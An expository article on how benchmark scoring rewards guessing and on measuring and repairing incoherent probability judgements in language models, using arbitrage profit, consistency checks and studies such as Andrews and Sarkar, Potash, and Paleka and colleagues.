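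A long answer from a language model can resemble the author's book. If it contains hundreds of well-supported statements and ends with the claim that at least one of them is wrong, the whole is inconsistent, but deleting that claim would not correct any of the other statements. (A milder warning that some of them may be wrong creates no inconsistency, because it can be true even if they are all right.)

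### Penalties for wrong answers in benchmarks

The size of $W$ matters in practice because developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the scheme above, this sets $W$, and therefore the threshold, to 0, so a model gets a higher expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

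Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. At most one of the three could have been right, so if a wrong answer lost more than half the points that a right one gained, the model would have been certain to score higher by declining to answer all three times. If wrong answers lost no points, a model that asserted all 366 dates would be certain to gain a point.

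They propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. Substituting this penalty for $W$ gives

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1+t/(1-t)}=t$$

so answering pays exactly when the probability of being right is above $t$. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 (the paper gives 2 by mistake), and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. At a threshold of 0.5, nothing dominates Goldstein's three assertions, but at 0.75, silence does.

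In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks still used right-or-wrong grading. They mention one recent exception, a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold at one half. They also offer a version of their own proposal that gives a model $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. This version creates the same incentives as the original, because subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives back the original penalties.

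In the same work, the researchers tested having models abstain when their answers conflict. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether their two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the researchers kept the first answer. If not, they counted the model as abstaining. All four models gave fewer wrong answers under this procedure, but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cares only about accuracy scores has a reason not to use it.

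If the penalty for a mistake is at least as large as the reward for a correct answer, abstaining when the model's two answers exclude each other can't lower the expected score. At most one of the answers is right, and the model produced both in the same way, so the first should be right in no more than half of such cases. This guarantee is weaker than dominance, since the first answer to a particular question may well have been right. The procedure also can't detect a mistake that the model makes both times.

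Some benchmarks require an answer to every question. In one kind of logic test, a model reads some premises and labels a hypothesis "true", "false" or "unknown". Even "unknown" is a claim that can be wrong, since it means that the premises don't settle the matter. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) notes that models can give conflicting labels to a hypothesis and its negation when prompted with each separately. Suppose a model labels both "true". It gets one label right if the premises settle the matter either way, and neither right if they don't. Labelling the hypothesis "true" and its negation "false" would get both right or both wrong. No other pair of labels does better in every case, so even this contradiction is not a removable error when the model has to answer.

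Longer answers are harder to check because each contains many assertions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a method for checking answers to moral questions. A model answers three questions about a scenario, AI agents and human annotators translate the answers into formal logic, and the researchers check each pair of answers for conflicts. This can miss a conflict that only appears when all three answers are taken together, as in Goldstein's example, where any two of the three assertions are consistent.

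### The knowledge norm

Many philosophers would reject the idea that an inconsistent set of assertions can be acceptable if mistakes matter little enough. According to the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, a speaker should assert only what she knows. Nobody can know something false, so nobody can know every member of an inconsistent set. Goldstein points out that anyone who asserts such a set has broken the norm.

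No finite penalty gives the same result. For any values of $R$ and $W$, a lottery with more than $1+W/R$ tickets produces inconsistent beliefs that nothing dominates. If the penalty for a false belief is 99 times the reward for a true one, 101 tickets are enough.

The two approaches also disagree about consistent assertions. A lucky guess at a birthday earns full points, but it breaks the knowledge norm. On the usual view, nobody knows before the draw that a given lottery ticket will lose, so asserting this of even one ticket would break the norm. Removing just enough assertions to restore consistency would not help, because the speaker still wouldn't know that the remaining ones were true.

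The norm also explains, as the points scheme doesn't, why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. If the speaker knew the first half, she would believe it, which would make the second half false, so she can't know both. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. Like people, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. The models accepted the sentences much more often when a character was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't asserting it.

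Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations. When her evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, the models answered that she could assert only what she believed. This suggests that they apply a belief norm, under which people may assert whatever they believe. This norm would allow the author in the preface paradox to assert everything in her book. But the models' answers about what a listener should infer didn't match their answers about what a speaker could say, so it is unclear whether any single norm guides them. The experiment also doesn't show that a model's own assertions express beliefs.

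Goldstein notes that a speaker with middling confidence who follows the knowledge norm can't share much of what she has learned, although what she does say will be consistent. Some philosophers, including Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, therefore defend "weak" assertion, in which a speaker gives the most likely answer to each question. On their view, asserting not-A, not-B and "A or B" need not be a mistake.

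Littlejohn (2024) takes an intermediate position, arguing that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions that one knows to be inconsistent. In work that Goldstein cites, Littlejohn and Julien Dutant try to reconcile this with a knowledge norm for belief by treating the preface and lottery paradoxes differently. Someone who has written a careful book can be confident that she knows each claim in it, so she may believe them all. Someone with a lottery ticket is confident that she doesn't know it will lose, so she shouldn't believe that it will. Goldstein thinks that language models will break even this more permissive rule, because they can assert inconsistent claims without being confident that they know each one. In his own example, not-A has a probability of 0.6, which is too low for such confidence.

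The points scheme requires only sentences that are true or false, whereas the knowledge norm applies only to speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether language models can assert anything. But a person who repeats a model's three answers as her own is a speaker, and under the knowledge norm she shouldn't assert all three. She could instead report that A and B each have a probability of 0.4 and that "A or B" has a probability of 0.8, which is consistent and more informative.

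## How incoherent model probabilities are and what makes them more so

A person who reports probabilities for A, B and "A or B" asserts nothing inconsistent, but the numbers can still be incoherent, and language models' numbers often are. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They asked each question separately and combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any probability function, for example

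$$P(A)+P(B\land\neg A)-P(A\lor B)$$

In all four models, as in people, sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out near zero, while sums with more positive terms came out too high. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones, but none was coherent.

A pull towards one half would produce this pattern. Suppose coherent probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.8 for "A or B" each move a fifth of the way towards 0.5. They become 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74, so the sum above is 0.10 instead of 0. But 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A become 0.58 and 0.42, which still sum to 1, so a test using only negations would not detect the error. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people in one theory of human judgement, combine limited evidence with a prior expectation near one half. This is a conjecture, and their results fit a rival theory based on random noise about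 as well.

### Arbitrage profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure the incoherence of any finite set of answers with a single number, the arbitrage profit. A bettor treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. She may buy or sell fractions of tickets, up to one ticket in total, and looks for the largest profit she can be sure of. If $b_i$ is the number of tickets she buys on claim $X_i$ (negative if she sells) and $p_i$ is the model's probability, that profit is

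$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_w\;\sum_i b_i\bigl(v_w(X_i)-p_i\bigr)$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A, a bettor can sell it half a ticket on each at those prices and collect 0.60. A full ticket pays 1 if its claim is true, so she pays out 0.50 whether or not A is true and keeps 0.10.

The arbitrage profit is also a distance. For any given bets, the worst world is as bad for the bettor as the worst weighted average of worlds, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Every such average is a coherent set $q$, so we can imagine an opponent who picks $q$ and leaves her with $\sum_i b_i(q_i-p_i)$. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent has to choose before she does. She then puts her whole stake on the claim where $q$ and $p$ differ most, and the opponent's best choice is the coherent set that makes this difference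 smallest:

$$\ell(p)=\min_{q\text{ coherent}}\;\max_i|q_i-p_i|$$

So a profit of 0.10 means that someone could make the set coherent by changing each answer by at most 0.10, but could not do so with a smaller limit. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find this value.

The accuracy theorem instead uses straight-line distance, which is at least the largest single difference and at most $\sqrt n$ times that difference for $n$ answers. The largest guaranteed improvement in the total Brier score is therefore between $\ell^2$ and $n\ell^2$.

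### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which were below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

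Their main model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because OpenAI released it before the dates in the sample, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. Its average arbitrage profit over five runs was 0.002. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which also included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. The models' average Brier scores were much closer together, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The confidence interval for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but the interval for the difference in Brier score excluded zero for only 32.

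The Brier scores are close partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that distribution would expect an average score of about 0.205. Small incoherence also has little effect on accuracy, because the guaranteed improvement from projection depends on the square of the incoherence. For Mistral Small 3.2, projection would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.0028 per question, about 15% of the difference between the best and worst models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same bound is too small to matter.

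The models ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the period's stock prices, which could have improved their Brier scores. This needn't have made them less coherent, since a model that had memorized every outcome could give each one a probability of 0 or 1 and leave no arbitrage profit.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008.

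### More links between questions

Questions that connect several events make incoherence easier to find. In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each, plus 16 questions about combinations, such as whether both returns would fall below −1. Adding the combination questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original test.

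Some increase was to be expected. Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. The earlier example had three claims: that A and B differ in truth value, that B and C do, and that A and C do. Giving each claim a probability of 0.9 allows no profit on any two of them but a profit of 0.23 on all three.

The researchers therefore also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four about the ranges for one stock and four about combinations. In "linked" sets, the four combinations made up one whole range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different range, so this constraint didn't apply. The bettor's average profit was 0.001 higher for linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002. The model answered each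 question separately, without being shown which set it was in, so its answers were no worse in linked sets. The profit was higher because the extra constraint gave the bettor more ways to exploit those answers.

For this reason, we can't rank two models by their arbitrage profits on different sets of questions. Other measures don't solve the problem, because each treats the same errors differently:

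| Answers | Discrepancy | Arbitrage profit | Guaranteed Brier gain | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for A, 0.3 for not-A | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.0200 | 1 |
| 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.8 for "A or B" (A and B exclude each other) | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.0133 | 1 |
| 0.51 for A, 0.50 for not-A | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 1 |

A discrepancy of 0.20 yields a smaller profit when three answers share it than when two do, and a count of violations treats a discrepancy of 0.01 the same as one of 0.20. The token probabilities that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3.8-27B had an average discrepancy of 0.293 on pairs of questions, or a profit of 0.147. The profit for Mistral Small 3.2 was higher, at 0.199, but this doesn't show that Qwen's token probabilities are more coherent, because Mistral's figure comes from sets of 14 questions, which can be incoherent in many more ways than a pair.

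### Different readouts of the same model

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. They asked it the same 480 pairs of questions as Qwen3.8-27B:

| | Average discrepancy | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Both above one half | Both below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
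| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

Jev had the smallest average discrepancy, but discrepancies above 0.1 were less common in Qwen's stated probabilities. Most of Qwen's stated probabilities were 0.95 or 0.05, which sum to exactly 1 when the model gives one to a statement and the other to its negation. When the two probabilities didn't match in this way, their sum was usually far from 1.

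Jev was less coherent on sets of three. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, but Jev's separate probabilities for them summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. A pull towards one half may again be part of the explanation. Moving coherent answers 28% of the way to 0.5 would raise the average for a single label from 0.33 to 0.38 and lower the average for "either Y or Z" from 0.67 to 0.62, matching Jev's actual averages. But this pull doesn't explain Jev's average of 0.67 for "not X", which is almost exactly the coherent value.

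Jev's average discrepancy was 0.142 when its probability for the label was near one half and 0.018 when it was near 0 or 1. Qwen's token probabilities, by contrast, were almost as incoherent at high confidence as at low confidence. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, they averaged 0.11 for "the label applies" and 0.42 for "the label does not apply", which add up to 0.53 instead of 1.

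Near-certain answers can also make a model look coherent when it isn't well informed. Matta and colleagues compared stated probabilities, token probabilities and answer frequencies from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. In one test, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions and then asked the model how likely each answer was to be correct. The confidences in different answers to a question should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 5.1 with stated probabilities and 4.1 with token probabilities. The model was nearly certain of almost any answer it had just given.

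In two other tests, Matta and colleagues used two-step questions such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", which combines "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with "Where was David Fincher born?" They required the confidence in the answer to the full question to equal the product of the confidences for its two steps. The average discrepancy was 0.060 for stated probabilities, 0.268 for token probabilities and 0.257 for answer frequencies. The stated probabilities had the smallest discrepancy because they were almost always near 1. If a model gives all three answers a probability of 0.99, the product for the two steps is 0.98, and the discrepancy is only 0.01 even if every answer is wrong.

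They also expected the model to be at least as confident about the second step, with the director's name supplied, as about the full question. When confidence was measured by answer frequency, the model was less confident about the easier second step in 31% of cases. The rate was only 4.9% for readouts that stayed near certainty. In a smaller comparison of other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with no clear relation to model size.

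These cases need not all be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to Quentin Tarantino having directed *Fight Club* and is certain that Tarantino was born in Knoxville. If told that Fincher directed it, the model gives 0.6 to Denver. Its confidence falls from 0.9 on the full question to 0.6 on the easier one, but a single probability function can contain all these numbers, because the model was wrong about the director and the easier question gave the right one. The product test would also count this as a large violation, since 0.1 for Fincher times 0.6 for Denver is 0.06, far from 0.9.

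Sampling error adds more cases. If the most common answer had a true frequency of 0.8 for both questions, its frequency in 16 samples of each would be lower for the easier question about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations aren't sampling noise because taking more samples didn't reduce them, but they report checking this on paraphrases of one-step questions. The 31% shows that answer frequencies often fall when a question gets easier, but it doesn't measure how often the model is incoherent.

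### Irrelevant remarks, wording and format

Small additions to a prompt can make forecasts much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar inserted one of seven short remarks before each question to GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the remarks, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, raised the arbitrage profit. The largest increases, around tenfold, came from a remark that the user felt optimistic and one that the user's gut feeling was that "the probability is around 70%".

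The remark about the gut feeling is a questionable test of coherence. It came just before the question, so the user gave 70% to an event in one session and 70% to its negation in another. A model that gave the user's opinion a little weight would be responding to different evidence each time. Moving every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7 would make the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.04, for a profit of 0.02, ten times the original average. The remark about the phone battery doesn't have this problem, because a battery's charge is not evidence about a stock.

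Relevant information didn't always make the forecasts more coherent either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to count those returns itself and then adjust the result by judgement raised the profit considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it much more. Supplying more information may therefore make forecasts less coherent, although they could still be more accurate.

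*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) used the same measure to compare question formats. Dragonevskiy asked small Qwen2.5 models the same questions in Russian, with "yes" or "no" as answers, and in English, with "true" or "false". Within a single format, the median profit was 0.024 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and almost zero for those with 3 and 7 billion. Bets between the two formats earned an average of 0.151 for the 1.5-billion model, 0.021 for the 3-billion model and 0.064 for the 7-billion model, so the 7-billion model was less consistent across formats than the 3-billion one.

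Part of the apparent coherence within a format came from extreme confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model gave almost every answer a probability close to 0 or 1. The median profit was zero on questions about capital cities, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. The maximum for a pair of answers is 0.5, which requires the model to give probability 1 to both a claim and its negation, 0 to both, or 1 to a claim in one format and 0 in the other. The model was therefore often close to certain about mountains and rivers, but its answer depended on how the question was asked.

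### Asking related questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its negation together also lowered the profit, but asking about two loosely related events together raised it. Asking questions together therefore helps when their logical relation is obvious. With all 14 questions in one prompt, a model can assign a probability to each of the four ranges and get every other answer by addition.

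Repeating a question and averaging the answers helped much less. Averaging can never raise the average arbitrage profit, but here it lowered the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the incoherence therefore didn't come from random variation in the answers.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the probabilities given in separate chats with those given in a single dialogue. They used 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, a stricter threshold should never be more probable than a looser one, and rewording a question should not change the answer. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to someone else winning. It also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70%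 of Donbass by a certain date, but 80% to it controlling at least 75%.

For almost every combination of rule and model, the model's answers in separate chats violated the rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single dialogue, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next.

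Their rates exaggerate how serious the incoherence is. They counted any difference as a violation, however small, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some pairs could differ by chance. Each threshold scenario contained six questions, which made 15 pairs that could be out of order. One of the rewordings also changed the meaning, since a court can block a policy temporarily without striking it down. But these problems affect both conditions, so they don't explain why the rates fell so sharply in a single dialogue.

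A model can follow one rule of probability almost perfectly and still break another, as GPT-5 did in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). In each of 553 sessions, it answered 78 questions about who would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election, and could see only its last seven answers. Its probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state should add up to 1, and their sum was off by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people who had answered the same questions. But when GPT-5 judged how likely two results were to happen together, 18.8% of the time it gave the pair a higher probability than one of the results alone. People did so 58.5% of the time.

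The order of the questions may explain some of this. The questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could still see its probability for one candidate when it gave the other's. When it answered most of the later questions, it could no longer see its answers about single states. Its probabilities for the four possible combinations of winners in two states still summed almost exactly to 1, so GPT-5 did not simply get worse at adding up probabilities as the questions got longer.

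Asking questions together doesn't make every system more coherent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its average discrepancy on negations was 0.064, the same as with separate requests. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so it is unclear whether its answers within one request can influence each other.

### What a violation can be blamed on

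Each of these tests measures a model's beliefs through a readout. As Matta and colleagues point out, a violation means that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the readout misreports them, or both. The violation alone doesn't show which. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, while its stated probabilities summed to 1.05. If the network has a single credence in each statement, at least one of these readouts misreports it.

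Software errors can also make a model's probabilities look incoherent. In Dragonevskiy's first run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". The program therefore counted some answers as their opposites, and he had to discard the run. He had checked that enough of the probability fell on valid answers, but he only found the error by comparing probabilities across formats.

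Researchers can rule out some causes of incoherence by repeating or rewording a question. Jev's answers to identical requests varied slightly, but this variation would produce an average discrepancy of only 0.013, about a fifth of what Li and colleagues found. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and for "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its discrepancy on negations. The discrepancy on negations may therefore come from sensitivity to wording in general rather than a particular difficulty with "not".

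Matta and colleagues propose using paraphrases to separate the two hypotheses. If a readout gives the same result for every wording of a question and still violates the axioms, they would attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. Their answer frequencies changed by an average of 0.163 between paraphrases, so by this standard they can't yet attribute the violations they found with those frequencies to the model's beliefs.

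Passing the paraphrase test wouldn't show that a readout reports the model's credences accurately either. A model could have coherent credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in not-A, while the readout always returned the square of the credence. The readout would pass the test, because it would give 0.49 and 0.09 however the two questions were worded. But those numbers would sum to 0.58, even though the model's credences were coherent.

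## Whether incoherence predicts error and whether repair reduces it

Someone who relies on a model's probabilities might treat incoherence as a warning that they are inaccurate, or might remove it to try to make them more accurate. Either approach could work without the other. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A, and A is false. The Brier penalty is 1.30, and projecting the pair onto the nearest coherent one, 0.8 and 0.2, only lowers it to 1.28. Distrusting such pairs would protect a user from a large error that projection barely reduces.

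### Two estimates of one probability

To test the warning, a researcher needs to know the correct probabilities. In *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), Peter Potash invented situations in which he could calculate them exactly, and questioned seven models about each. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees the sources' track records, but nothing says which kind of source the *Vigoum Gazette* is. In separate sessions, Potash asked how likely the plant was to close, how likely the *Gazette* was to be careful or careless, and how likely the plant was to close supposing that the *Gazette* was one or the other. By the law of total probability, coherent answers satisfy

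$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

where $X$ is the closure, $z$ runs over the two kinds of source, and the bar means "given". The correct values here are 0.307 on the left and 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 on the right, which also comes to 0.307.

Each model thus gives a direct estimate, and a researcher can calculate a second one from its other answers. Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the change from 1% to 2% is about as large as the change from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

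A gap might appear only because the model reacts to small changes in wording. To separate this noise from lasting incoherence, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If a question has a true gap $\mu$ and each wording adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the three gaps contains noise with variance $\sigma^2/3$. He therefore squared these averages, took their mean over the questions, subtracted $\sigma^2/3$, and called the square root of the result the persistent residual. If a model's gaps on each question scatter around zero from one wording to another, its persistent residual is near zero, however widely they scatter.

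| Model | Average gap | Persistent residual | Rank correlation of gap and error | Average error, gap up to 0.1 | Average error, gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
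| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Errors are measured on the direct answers, in log-odds. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 only four. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but Gemini's mostly persisted across wordings, while GLM's came mostly from wording and should shrink if answers are averaged over several wordings. The persistent residual was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. DeepSeek's residual was larger than its average gap because its two estimates agreed almost exactly on most questions and differed consistently on a few, and squaring gives those few more weight.

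Longer reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When a model reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another, its gap was not reliably smaller or larger.

### Why larger gaps go with larger errors

Some of the relation between incoherence and error is arithmetic. The gap between two estimates can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth, so a gap of 0.5 means that at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error, compared with the table's lowest figure of 0.40.

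Real errors are not independent, though. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers had an average error of 0.34 and its rebuilt answers 0.33, yet the two sets of answers differed by only 0.08. Most of the error must be common to both sets, and shared error can't produce a gap between them. Arithmetic alone would then give a correlation close to zero, so GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation of 0.62 needs another explanation.

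The mix of questions may partly explain why incoherence predicts error. Some items stated every number, and others gave only words such as "usually". Over all models, the direct answers had an average error of 0.09 on items with stated numbers and 0.69 on items with verbal descriptions. GPT's average gap was at most 0.012 in each group of items with stated numbers, and between 0.04 and 0.16 in the groups with verbal descriptions. A large gap is therefore partly a sign of a vague question, which a user could recognize without checking coherence. Part of the error on vague questions also comes from disagreement about what number "usually" stands for, and a model can be perfectly consistent about that number while differing from the person who wrote the question.

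A large gap also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.5, the rebuilt one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. Over all questions, the rebuilt estimate was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so always switching to it would make the answer worse more often than better.

In one case, Potash gave the models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of which line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries that had been charged slowly. Most of those came from the line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were all correct, but it didn't combine them, which would have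 given the right answer, 0.605.

### Comparing forecasters before the outcome is known

Coherence might also help to choose between models, which would be valuable for forecasts of events years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), using models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took questions from prediction markets and wrote others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They then had a language model build logically related questions from these. Once the outcomes were known, they compared each forecaster's violations of ten consistency rules with its Brier score.

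Their measure of a violation is the largest improvement in the logarithmic score that someone could guarantee by replacing the answers. It is on a different scale from Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit: 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation is a violation of 0.01 but a profit of 0.05. Here are some of the correlations between the average violation and the Brier score, where a positive number means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate:

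| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest rule gave contradictory results on the two sets of questions, while the rule for conditional probabilities predicted error well on both. But each correlation comes from fewer than 15 forecasters, several of which are the same model with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below the correlations for all ten rules.

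Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the law of total probability hardly distinguished good forecasters from bad ones, whereas Potash found that such violations predicted errors. These results are compatible because Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters with one another, while Potash compared a single model's answers to different questions. A model's worst answers can be its least coherent ones even if the most coherent model is not the most accurate.

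### A ceiling on the guaranteed gain

How much could a user gain by making the answers coherent? The earlier comparison of arbitrage profit with straight-line distance limits the guaranteed fall in the total Brier score to $ne^2$ for $n$ answers with an arbitrage profit of $e$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{guaranteed fall in the average Brier score}\;\le\;e^2$$

In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, the average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.002 would allow a guaranteed fall in the Brier score of at most 0.000004, and a profit of 0.2 would allow a fall of at most 0.04. The Brier scores in those tests were all near 0.2, so these limits are about 0.002% and 20% of the score.

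For an average over many sets, however, the ceiling is the mean of the squared profits, which can be much larger than the square of the mean profit. A model that is perfectly coherent on 99 sets and has a profit of 0.2 on the hundredth also averages 0.002, but its ceiling is 0.0004, a hundred times the square of that average. GPT-OSS-120B had a profit of at least 0.01 on six of 100 stock-days, so its ceiling is at least 0.000006.

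The ceiling limits only the guaranteed gain. For a claim and its negation, the projection gains exactly the guaranteed amount whichever is true. For other sets of claims, it can gain more in some worlds. In the earlier example of E and F, the guaranteed gain was 0.08, but the gain was 0.48 if F happened and E did not.

### Repairing forecasts one question at a time

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test repair. Given a question, it writes logically related questions, asks a model all of them, and replaces the answers with the coherent set that guarantees the largest improvement in the logarithmic score. It then returns the new answer to the original question. For a question and a paraphrase, the log-odds of the new answer are the average of the log-odds of the two old ones.

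The program's answers can still be incoherent, because it uses different related questions for each question it answers. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers the original question with about 0.55, by combining the first two numbers, and the paraphrase with about 0.65, by combining the last two. Applying the program to its own output brings the answers closer together but multiplies the number of model calls. With all ten rules, one round takes 49 calls per question and four rounds take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, at an estimated $2,500 per question even with the cheap model GPT-4o mini.

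The researchers therefore tried only a few rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds:

| Rule used for repair | Violation of that rule | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
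| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

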